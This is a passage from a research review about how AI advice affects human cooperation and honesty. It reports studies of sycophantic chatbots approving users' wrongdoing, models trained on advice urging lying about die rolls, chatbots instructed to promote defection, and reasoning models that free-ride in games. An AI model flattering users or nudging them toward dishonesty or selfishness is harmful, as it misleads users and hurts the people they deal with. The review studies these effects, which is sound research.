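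The game also limited what a cooperative assistant could achieve. Once a group expects to reach 30 tokens, every further token is a loss to the person who gives it, so it is not surprising that the increase faded. The selfish assistants gave advice in every round, and it kept influencing players throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted if the advice had stopped.

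The effect of the advice depended on players' own inclinations. Among players the test had classed as cooperative, only the selfish assistants changed how much they cooperated compared with the control groups, while among individualistic players only the personalised cooperative assistant did. A simple explanation is that advice has little effect when it recommends what a person was already inclined to do.

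The conversations suggest how the selfish advice worked. Players objected more often to suggestions that they give more, whereas they tended to respond to suggestions that they give less by doing calculations. One player noted that the group had reached 31 in the previous round, when the player had given 8, so giving 7 might still leave it at 30. This was correct only if nobody else did the same. All five players had an assistant with the same instructions, and if each had cut one token, the total would have fallen to 26.

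Møller and colleagues also cite five studies in which AI did little or nothing to increase cooperation. They suggest that earlier assistants mostly supplied information, while theirs tried to persuade. In one of the five studies, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave only some players AI assistance in a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and found no significant change in overall cooperation.

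### Advice that takes no side

*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) compared human advice with chatbot advice that pushed no particular choice. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use than advice from a chatbot that researchers have secretly told to promote defection. Participants played three games for small stakes, with each token worth one US cent.

In one game, a stag hunt, a player who chose the safe option always got 50 tokens. Two players who both took the risky option got 100 each, but a player who took it alone got nothing. The risky option was therefore worth taking if the partner was at least 50% likely to take it too. In a two-player public goods game, each player started with 100 tokens and could put any number into a fund, which grew by half and which the two players then split equally. A player got back 0.75 tokens for each token they contributed. In a dictator game,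 one player decided how many of 100 tokens to give to another, who had no say.

Advice from both humans and chatbots made people more prosocial, and human advice had the larger effect. Babin and Chauhan's abstract reports a 14% higher probability of choosing the cooperative option in the stag hunt, 19% higher contributions to the public fund and 8% higher giving in the dictator game. It attributes these figures to human advice, but it is unclear whether the comparison is with chatbot advice or with no advice, and whether the figures are percentages or percentage points. If half of the comparison group chose the cooperative option in the stag hunt, a 14% increase could bring the share to 57% or to 64%. The figures do not give the effect of chatbot advice on its own.

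The human and chatbot advice also differed in content. Earlier players had written the human advice after playing the games themselves, and Babin and Chauhan found it more specific, more intuitive and more concerned with norms. The chatbot texts, which appear in a 2024 supplement to *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, discuss risk and strategy, and many avoid recommending a choice. For the stag hunt, they suggest that players consider their tolerance for risk and note that no strategy is definitively correct. For the public goods game, they mention the greater good and the appeal of contributing fully, but also warn about free-riders and tell players not to be afraid to defect.

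Some of the chatbot advice was wrong. One text recommends aiming for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, and says this occurs when everyone contributes the same amount. In this game, if players care only about their own tokens, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The same text suggests opening with a moderate contribution as a signal to the other player, even though the game had only one round and neither player could see the other's choice. A reader could hardly have learned what to do from this, so the larger effect of human advice may be due more to the chatbot text being bland and muddled than to its coming from a machine.

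A further problem is that some participants chose their source of advice. One group picked human or chatbot advice for free, and another could buy up to three pieces, at 5 tokens for the first. Players preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it. But people who prefer human advice may be more cooperative to begin with. Suppose 100 players will cooperate whatever they read and 100 will defect. If 60 of the cooperators and 40 of the defectors choose human advice, 60% of those with human advice will cooperate, compared with 40% of those with chatbot advice, even though the advice changed nobody's choice.

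Babin and Chauhan also assigned the source at random in one group and paid players for correctly guessing whether a person or a chatbot had written what they read. This group provides the study's best evidence about the texts themselves, because players neither chose the source nor were told what it was. The three figures in the abstract are not linked to this group.

Unlike a fixed text, today's chatbots can discuss a choice and answer questions about it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. The participants knew that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the split with a chatbot running GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The chatbot's instructions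 described the decision and told it to stay on topic, without favouring a larger or smaller donation.

There was no statistically significant difference in average donations between participants who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who got no advice (£30.40). Participants still rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from a human adviser, and gave reasons and facts about the charity more often.

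This is only weak evidence of no effect. The average donation was £4.60 lower with the chatbot than without advice, and the test result implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a moderate decrease remains possible. The researchers' own Bayesian analysis found that the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

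The chatbot may have changed so little because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and approve of their plans. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Participants would have given more if they had followed these suggestions closely. What they said they would give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave afterwards.

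### Advice against a player's own judgement

If an adviser mostly agrees with people, we can't tell how far they would follow it when it disagrees. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, examined this in a trust game, which has a different structure from the games above. One player can keep some money or hand all of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount handed over, and the partner then either returns half or keeps everything. A first player who hands over 10 tokens gets back 15 or nothing, so handing them over beats keeping them on average only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to return half.

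*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an early description of the project, reports that players changed partners every round. In one round, the first player received a recommendation based on the new partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from an expert or an AI. The researchers compared the recommendation with the player's own intuition and with the choices of a control group that had seen the same history without advice. Because the advice came only once, players had no experience that could justify trusting it over their own judgement.

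*Trust and reliance on AI* found that participants often followed the AI's advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This frequently led to inefficient outcomes for them and undesirable effects on others. For example, a player might follow advice not to trust a partner who had always returned the money, and both would miss the gains from the tripled sum. A player might also follow advice to hand money to someone who had always kept it. Overreliance therefore makes the outcome depend more on the adviser, but doesn't necessarily reduce cooperation.

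*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reports that participants in a study by Klingbeil and colleagues followed ChatGPT more often than human advice, including advice from an expert. The thesis tested a simplified version of the game with 71 participants, nearly all young women and mostly psychology students. They saw three past moves by each supposed partner and received 16 recommendations that seemed to come from ChatGPT and 16 that seemed to come from another participant. They followed both about equally often. The sample was too small to settle the matter, since the thesis's own calculation called for at least 104 participants, and other changes to the game could also explain the different result.

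### Does the content or the source matter more?

The source of advice has no consistent effect across these experiments. Human advice had a larger effect than chatbot advice in Babin and Chauhan's games, ChatGPT's advice had a larger effect than experts' in Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, and neither source had a clearly larger effect in the other two comparisons. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on dishonesty in which telling people that advice came from an AI did not change how they responded to it.

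The content of advice is a better guide to its effect than whether it comes from a human or an AI. Studies by Aharon and colleagues and by Møller and colleagues used the same kind of chatbot to push people in opposite directions, and where behaviour changed, it changed in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Differences in content may also explain some of the disagreement between studies about whether the source matters. Human advice had more effect when it was specific and the chatbot's was not, but when both suggested nearly the same donation, people gave similar amounts.

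In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the one direct test with live conversations, an uninstructed chatbot did not detectably reduce generosity. But the experiment measured donations, and donors don't have to predict a partner's choice. Advice can change how they feel about keeping the money, but it can't lower donations by making other people sound selfish, as it can with contributions to a shared pot. *Decision making following advice from humans and AI* (DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom, 2026), a set of studies registered in August, uses the dictator game, which also doesn't require people to predict a partner's choice. One of the studies asks 950 people how socially appropriate they find different ways of splitting $10, and could show whether advice changes normative beliefs. Researchers would need to test an uninstructed chatbot in a game where people's expectations of each other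 matter to find out whether advice changes those expectations.

Researchers would also have to study real conversations. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with people who had their own plans for the money, the same model suggested giving well under half to charity.

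## Does AI advice give people an excuse to act selfishly?

People may follow selfish advice without finding it convincing. Suppose someone on the private road wants to pay less for the gravel but would feel bad about it, and a chatbot replies that nobody could blame a family on a tight budget. They have learned nothing new about their budget or the neighbours, but they now have a reason they can give themselves and any neighbour who asks, and they can add that the chatbot suggested paying less. In the earlier model of the prisoner's dilemma, such a reply lowers m, which measures how bad a player feels about defecting on a cooperator.

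Leib and colleagues designed their dishonesty experiment around this idea. They argue that people tempted to break an ethical rule for profit do so as long as they can justify it, and that advice can provide both a justification and someone to share the blame with. They cite earlier research in which people shifted responsibility for bad outcomes onto other people and onto AI systems.

If advice works as an excuse, its effects should differ from those of a good argument. People should be more willing to follow an argument when it is sound and they trust whoever makes it, while an excuse can work even if they don't trust the adviser. An excuse should also only make people more selfish, because nobody needs one to be honest or generous. Players in the prisoner's dilemma experiment may have followed a chatbot they knew to be biased towards defection partly because it gave them an excuse, but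 that can't explain why others followed a chatbot they knew to be biased towards cooperation.

### Advice to lie about a die roll

In a social dilemma, selfish advice can also lower what players expect from each other, so the effect of having an excuse is hard to isolate. Leib and colleagues avoided this problem with a task that people do alone. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, and a random 10% of them were paid £0.50 per point reported. The researchers couldn't check any single report, but honest reports average 3.5, so they could tell from a group's average how much it had lied.

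The lies cost the researchers money and did not hurt any other participant, so the task is related to the games in earlier sections but is not the same kind of game. Leib and colleagues point to studies in which people who lied in the task were also more likely to use public transport without paying, a form of free-riding, or to miss work without a reason.

Leib and colleagues first recruited 367 people to write advice for later participants. Some writers would earn £3 if a reader reported the roll honestly, and others if a reader reported a six. They had to write at least 50 words, without using numbers or revealing their incentive. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an early open-source language model, on these texts to produce similar ones. They picked 80 texts that two coders had found coherent and clear. Half were from people and half from GPT-J, and each half had 20 texts encouraging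 honesty and 20 encouraging readers to report a six.

Another 1,817 people then did the task in nine groups of about 200. One group received no advice and reported 3.99 on average. Everyone else read a single text that urged either honesty or dishonesty. Half of the texts came from people and half from GPT-J, and only some participants learned which. The rest knew that either source was equally likely. These were the average reports, with those for disclosed sources worked out from the coefficients in Leib and colleagues' regression:

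| Advice | AI, undisclosed | Human, undisclosed | AI, disclosed | Human, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.01 | 3.93 | 4.07 | 3.88 |
| Dishonest | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.62 | 4.59 |

When participants did not know the source, dishonest advice from GPT-J raised the average by 0.61 compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.89). Honest advice from GPT-J changed it by only 0.02. Human advice had almost the same effects, and disclosing the source made no detectable difference. Participants who guessed the source were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

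People who lied often reported less than a six. Always reporting a six raises a person's average report by 2.5. If every liar had done this, an average of 3.99 would mean that about 20% of the group lied, and 33% of all reports would be sixes. Only 21% were, so most of the excess came from smaller lies, such as turning a two into a four. After dishonest advice from GPT-J, the same calculation gives 53% sixes, but the actual share was 32%. People who cared only about the money would have reported a six every time. Smaller lies make more sense for people who also want to think of themselves as fairly honest, and an excuse is most useful to them.

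After reporting their roll, participants also answered questions about lying. Among those who knew the source of the advice, people who had read dishonest advice rated reporting a higher number as more justifiable (41 against 28 on a 0 to 100 scale), more appropriate (34 against 26) and more common (76 against 67) than people who had read honest advice did. The ratings were similar for human and AI advice.

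The evidence that advice helped people justify lying was stronger than the evidence that it let them share the blame. Participants rated who was responsible for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely themselves) to 100 (entirely the adviser), and the average was 28 for AI advice and 27 for human advice. People who put more of the responsibility on the adviser did not report higher numbers, whereas people who found lying more justifiable or more common did.

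The four ratings are weak evidence about cause and effect. When Leib and colleagues added them to their regression, the gap between dishonest and honest advice from GPT-J shrank from 0.59 to 0.40, so the ratings account for about a third of the gap at most. The researchers also warn that people may have lied first and adjusted their opinion of lying afterwards. Dishonest advice also made lying seem more common, so people may have lied partly because they thought others did, and not only because the advice gave them an excuse.

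Participants could also have taken the advice as permission from the researchers, who had introduced it as help with the decision, and the design can't rule this out. Leib and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on paying advisers only for sixes. They recruited another 207 advisers, who earned the same amount as their reader, and trained GPT-J on those texts as well. Reports were again higher than those of people without advice. The difference was clear in three of the four new groups and less certain in the fourth.

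### Why didn't honest advice work?

If people use AI advice as an excuse to act selfishly, dishonest advice should change their behavior and honest advice should not. But honest advice also could not have changed the average reported die roll, 3.99, by as much. Complete honesty would have lowered it by only 0.49, while everyone reporting a six would have raised it by 2.01.

Dishonest advice from GPT-J moved the average about 30% as far as it could have gone. Honest advice that was equally effective by this measure would have lowered the average by about 0.15. The experiment could easily have missed a change of that size, since the confidence interval for the effect of GPT-J's honest advice runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31. Honest advice could even have removed half of the lying without the researchers detecting it. Combining all four groups that read honest advice gives an average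 of about 3.97 but adds little precision, because only about 213 people did the task without advice.

People may also have been harder to persuade with honest advice, because it could only change the reports of those who would otherwise have lied, and they presumably already knew that lying is wrong. Dishonest advice could influence everyone else, including people who had hesitated to lie.

Moral messages can work when many people are behaving selfishly. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's golden-rule message raised contributions that had fallen to a low level, though partly by changing what players expected of their partners.

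A fairer test of the asymmetry would use a version of the die task in which people without advice report an average of about 4.75, halfway between the average if everyone were honest and the average if everyone reported a six. Honest and dishonest advice would then have equal room to shift the average. If honest advice still had no effect, the excuse explanation would be much more convincing.

### Sycophantic advice

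The texts in the die experiment urged every reader in a chosen direction. In ordinary use, people often tell a chatbot what they have done or would like to do, and its replies tend to be approving. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

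The 49% figure is a gap in percentage points. *Are you the asshole?*, a news article about an earlier version of the study, reports approval rates of 39% for people and 86% for the models on more than 3,000 requests for advice. A relative increase of 49% over the human rate would have put the models at 58%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On a third set of statements, about deception, lawbreaking and other harmful behaviour, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

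A model can approve of a user's behavior in language that sounds neutral. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they had been wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A reply like this gives the user a respectable motive to repeat to others.

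Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how approving replies affect the people who receive them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a seven-point scale, after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

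| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people's sense of being in the right rose 25% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell 10%. The effects were smallest in these chats, perhaps because people had more information about their own conflict than the model had and had already formed an opinion. They still preferred the approving model. They rated its answers 0.46 points higher, and they scored 0.43 points higher on trust in its competence, 0.45 on trust in its integrity and 0.61 on willingness to use it again.

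It isn't clear that the approving replies worked as excuses. Participants trusted a reply less and considered it worse when they believed that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. This would make sense if they were using the replies as excuses. However, approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, as an argument from a trusted source would. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so some participants may have forgotten to consider it.

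### Criticism of the sycophancy experiments

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study, together with a reply, both under the title *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's main objection that online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they are often sycophantic too.

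Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, since people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline, and paid online workers gave similar judgements. It is not known whether friends would approve more or less often. Meng's objection applies to the approval rates but not to the three experiments, which compared one reply with another.

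A more serious limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. In the live chats, people who received approval rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who received disapproval. Approval could have raised the rating by one point, disapproval could have lowered it by one, or both could have contributed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, add that the study can't show how people would have judged the conflict without talking to an AI. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to design because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

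*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an additional study in which 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The researchers tried to make the second chatbot neutral by using another AI model to strip approving language from its replies. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that disapproval may account for part of the earlier effect, although blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

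### Stated intentions and paid choices

Cheng and colleagues asked participants in their experiments whether they agreed with statements about repairing their conflicts, such as "I should apologize for what happened." By agreeing, participants expressed a belief about what they should do, but they did not have to act on it. People often fail to make apologies they know they owe, and some apologise to keep the peace while believing they were right.

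The messages participants wrote to the other person are closer to actual behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of writers apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving AI reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. But the conflict was imagined, so participants lost no money or pride by writing these messages.

Money could make an excuse more or less influential. A player who could gain several pounds by free-riding has more use for an excuse than someone filling in a questionnaire, but also more reason to think for themselves. We therefore can't use the results on stated intentions to predict the size of the effect in a paid game.

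Conlon and Schwardmann tested mostly paid choices. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, which included a prisoner's dilemma, a dictator game and a three-player public goods game. Before each choice, participants said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided alone, and in others they first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

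Across all 30 tasks, the AI chats pulled people away from their leanings. The two sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The pattern in the moral and strategic tasks was not significantly different, although people who lean towards selfishness should become more selfish after a chat if sycophantic advice works as an excuse. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the sides to move apart.

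The chatbot's arguments apparently influenced participants more than its approval did. It still raised some considerations against each participant's leaning, which the participant was more likely to have overlooked than those in favour. When the chatbot was instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the pull towards the middle disappeared. Even with this sycophancy, the two sides did not move significantly further apart than without a chat, so it did not appear to make people act more strongly on their first inclination.

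The result is only partly reassuring for cooperation, because the chats also pulled people away from generous leanings. Averaged over all tasks, people leaning towards the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations less after a chat, and people leaning towards the lower option chose 0.10 more. Suppose these averages hold in a public goods game where 80% of players lean towards contributing a lot. The average contribution would change by

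0.8 × (−0.11) + 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.068 standard deviations.

This is a small drop, but it would occur without any selfish instructions, simply because more people start on the generous side.

Results from the prisoner's dilemma are harder to interpret because players have only two options. Someone who leans towards defecting can only change their mind by switching to cooperating, and vice versa. Random changes of mind would therefore bring the two groups' choices closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this in the tasks with only two options. But random changes can't explain the overall result, since the chats also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

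The chats also affected what people believed about others. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing how many others had chosen each option or gone above a certain amount, and the chats brought the two sides' guesses 0.11 standard deviations closer together. People apparently treated the chatbot's replies as information about other participants. In a social dilemma, that could change the choices of conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to, even if the replies gave them no excuse to act selfishly.

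### Do people look for excuses?

Advice could weaken cooperation more if people sought approval when they wanted to be selfish. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people each discussed a personal situation with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

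Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' result if people like some approval but not unlimited amounts. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice between approval and almost none.

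Participants in the paid tasks were also less interested in talking to a chatbot about moral or strategic choices than about other ones. If many had wanted an excuse for keeping money, they would probably have been more interested in discussing those choices. But the experiment was anonymous, only a few dollars were at stake, and nobody would ask them for their reasons. A person who has to face the neighbours after paying too little for the gravel may feel a greater need for an excuse.

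Approval can also lead to more self-centred advice. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot gave less prosocial and more user-focused advice than the neutral and challenging ones, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow the advice. The conversations were about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, and the researchers had chosen topics where approval might do harm.

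### Does disclosure take the excuse away?

Lawmakers often propose disclosure as a protection against harmful AI advice. In the die experiment, it made no difference whether participants knew that dishonest advice came from an AI. Cheng and colleagues found the same when they told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, and others saw one adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, and a control group saw no banner.

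The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but did not reliably make them less convinced they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. This is consistent with people using the advice as an excuse, since they can doubt an adviser and still use its approval to justify themselves.

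The result for willingness to repair is less certain than the title suggests. The confidence interval for the second warning banner ranges from a decrease of 0.05 standard deviations to an increase of 0.17. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, approval lowered willingness to repair by roughly 0.26 standard deviations compared with disapproval, so the warning could have offset as much as two thirds of such an effect, or none of it.

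Disclosure does seem to matter when a text asks people to be generous. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave participants in a charity experiment fundraising letters written by an AI or by a person, sometimes with edits by the other. All the letters raised donations by similar amounts when participants did not know how they were written. The increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that an AI had written or edited the letter.

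Weaker disclosure in the die experiment doesn't explain the difference in results. Although participants who weren't told the source knew there was a 50% chance that an AI had written the advice, Leib and colleagues told others that their dishonest advice definitely came from an AI or definitely came from a person. Those two groups' reports averaged 4.62 and 4.59, respectively.

One possible reason is that the texts had different purposes. A fundraising letter may work partly because readers believe someone cared enough about the cause to write it, and AI involvement could weaken that belief. Advice to report a higher number doesn't depend on the writer's sincerity in the same way.

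Disclosure may also provide an excuse. Someone who would rather keep their money but feels bad about ignoring an appeal can tell themselves that a machine wrote it. Someone given a welcome reason to lie has no similar motive to dismiss its source. If so, disclosure would weaken appeals to give without weakening advice that encourages selfishness. The die experiment can't test whether disclosure weakens appeals to behave well, because advice to be honest had no detectable effect for disclosure to remove.

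To test directly whether people use AI advice as an excuse to act selfishly, researchers could give them real money and an AI-written text containing either a request to donate it or reasons to keep it. They would tell half of each group that an AI wrote the text. If disclosure reduced the effect of the request but not of the reasons to keep the money, people would probably be using the advice as an excuse. If disclosure reduced both effects equally, people would more likely just be giving less weight to anything an AI writes.

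## What do AI systems recommend when self-interest and the common good conflict?

Most of the chatbots in the experiments so far had instructions to promote one choice or to approve of the user. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot about the gravel fund gets the model's default advice, so the effect on cooperation in everyday life depends on that advice.

Researchers study this in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. They can have a model play a game itself, as if it were one of the four households deciding what to pay, ask it to advise a household, or tell it that a neighbour refused to help someone and ask it to judge the neighbour. A model that plays generously does not necessarily advise generously, as Maier and colleagues found when they asked GPT-5.5 about the lottery prize.

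### How models play

Most of the research examines how AI systems themselves play social dilemma games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, with models from the same companies that answer without explicit reasoning. Each model played each game 100 times, one round at a time.

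In the prisoner's dilemma, each player started with 100 points and could keep them or give them to their partner, who received double. In the public goods game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them all into a shared pot, which doubled. The table shows how many times out of 100 the models cooperated.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
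| OpenAI: GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, though only slightly for Claude. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in a public goods game where players could join an institution that punished free-riders at a cost.

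Li and Shirado found a similar drop within a single model, GPT-4o. It cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when they made it write out 15 reasoning steps first. In one trial with five steps, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt had not told the model to maximise its own points, so at least some of the drop may come from a goal the model added rather than from a better understanding of the payoffs.

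It is hard to infer a model's advice from how it plays. Points have no value to a model, so its play depends on how it interprets its role. When it advises a client, the client's earnings are real. A reasoning model might treat those earnings as the goal and recommend free-riding, or it might consider whether the client will have to keep dealing with the other players. Li and Shirado did not test either possibility.

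### Differences between companies and generations

Newer models from different companies cooperate at very different rates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports results for 25 models from seven companies in 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. In the games that measured cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, GPT-5.4 48.4% and the small GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. For comparison, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

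The models reached these averages through different strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, much like a human conditional cooperator. It still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten.

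The strongest models Affonso tested played only against programmed strategies, and only once in each condition, while the smaller models also played against each other. How often a conditional cooperator cooperates depends on its partners, so small differences between models' cooperation rates mean little. But partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

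The wording of a game may affect a model's choices as much as which company built the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but in only 8.3% of its choices in Affonso's games. Its cooperation rate in Affonso's games never rose above 18.5%, even in the first round, before any partner had acted. Li and Shirado described the cooperative option as giving points to a partner. Affonso labeled the options with arbitrary letters, listed the payoffs and announced the number of rounds. Any of these differences could have made Affonso's games look more like a contest.

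Describing a company's models as cooperative or selfish in general is therefore risky. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating when it was no longer to their advantage. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models went from 8.3% to 56.8%. Both sources, however, report that Gemini models rarely forgive a partner who defects. In simpler games about dividing money, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, also found large differences, with four of ten leading models consistently more generous than people.

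### What training does to cooperation

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) examined how post-training changes how models play. It compared three versions from each of seven families of small open models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The base version had only the first stage of training. The second had also learned from demonstrations of good answers, and the third had further training on preferences or rewards.

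Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Averaged over six games with two options each, seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 points in the versions trained on demonstrations and 11 points in the fully trained ones. One plausible reason is a feedback loop in which a model responds to a defection by cooperating less, and its partner then cooperates less too.

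Post-training may teach models to take account of payoffs and past behaviour, rather than simply make them selfish. In the public goods game with the longer record, the base versions cooperated 59.8% of the time when each contributed unit returned 0.8 to the contributor, and 57.2% when it returned 0.4. They barely reacted even though the net loss on each contributed unit tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. With the same change, cooperation by the fully trained versions fell from 42.2% to 31.4%. The base models' higher cooperation may therefore reflect inattention more than a willingness to cooperate.

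Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that post-training raised contributions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, another family of open models. The models played ten rounds of the four-player, 20-token game described at the start. Versions trained to follow instructions began with higher contributions than base versions. Contributions then stayed level or rose at every model size, while people's contributions in the same game declined.

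Single-round tests can also mislead developers about whether the last stage of training made a model more cooperative. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, the fully trained versions cooperated 8.6 points more than the versions trained on demonstrations when they made a single choice, but 0.8 points less over 200 rounds, with large differences between model families.

### What models advise

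Few studies ask a model to advise one party to a social dilemma, and the models in them are old. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) asked text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to advise one of the people in each of 12 short scenarios. They ran each scenario three times. Three of the scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas. The others involved dividing something, accepting or rejecting a stingy offer, or punishing someone who had broken an agreement.

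The model's first recommendation was to cooperate in 29 of the 36 conversations, and it gave no clear recommendation in 4. When the researchers argued against the advice, the model changed it in 12 conversations. It often kept recommending cooperation even after they said the other party was an enemy or could not be trusted, which is bad advice for a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates only if others do.

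The model justified cooperation by appealing to generosity, guilt, goodwill and reputation. Goodwill and reputation matter most among people who will meet again. The scenarios did not specify this, but the model seems to have assumed it, and the assumption would usually be right for neighbours on a private road. In 15 conversations the model also suggested an option that was not listed. This is one way an adviser can do more than a player. For example, an adviser to one of the four households could change the dilemma by suggesting that everyone pay into an account they can all see.

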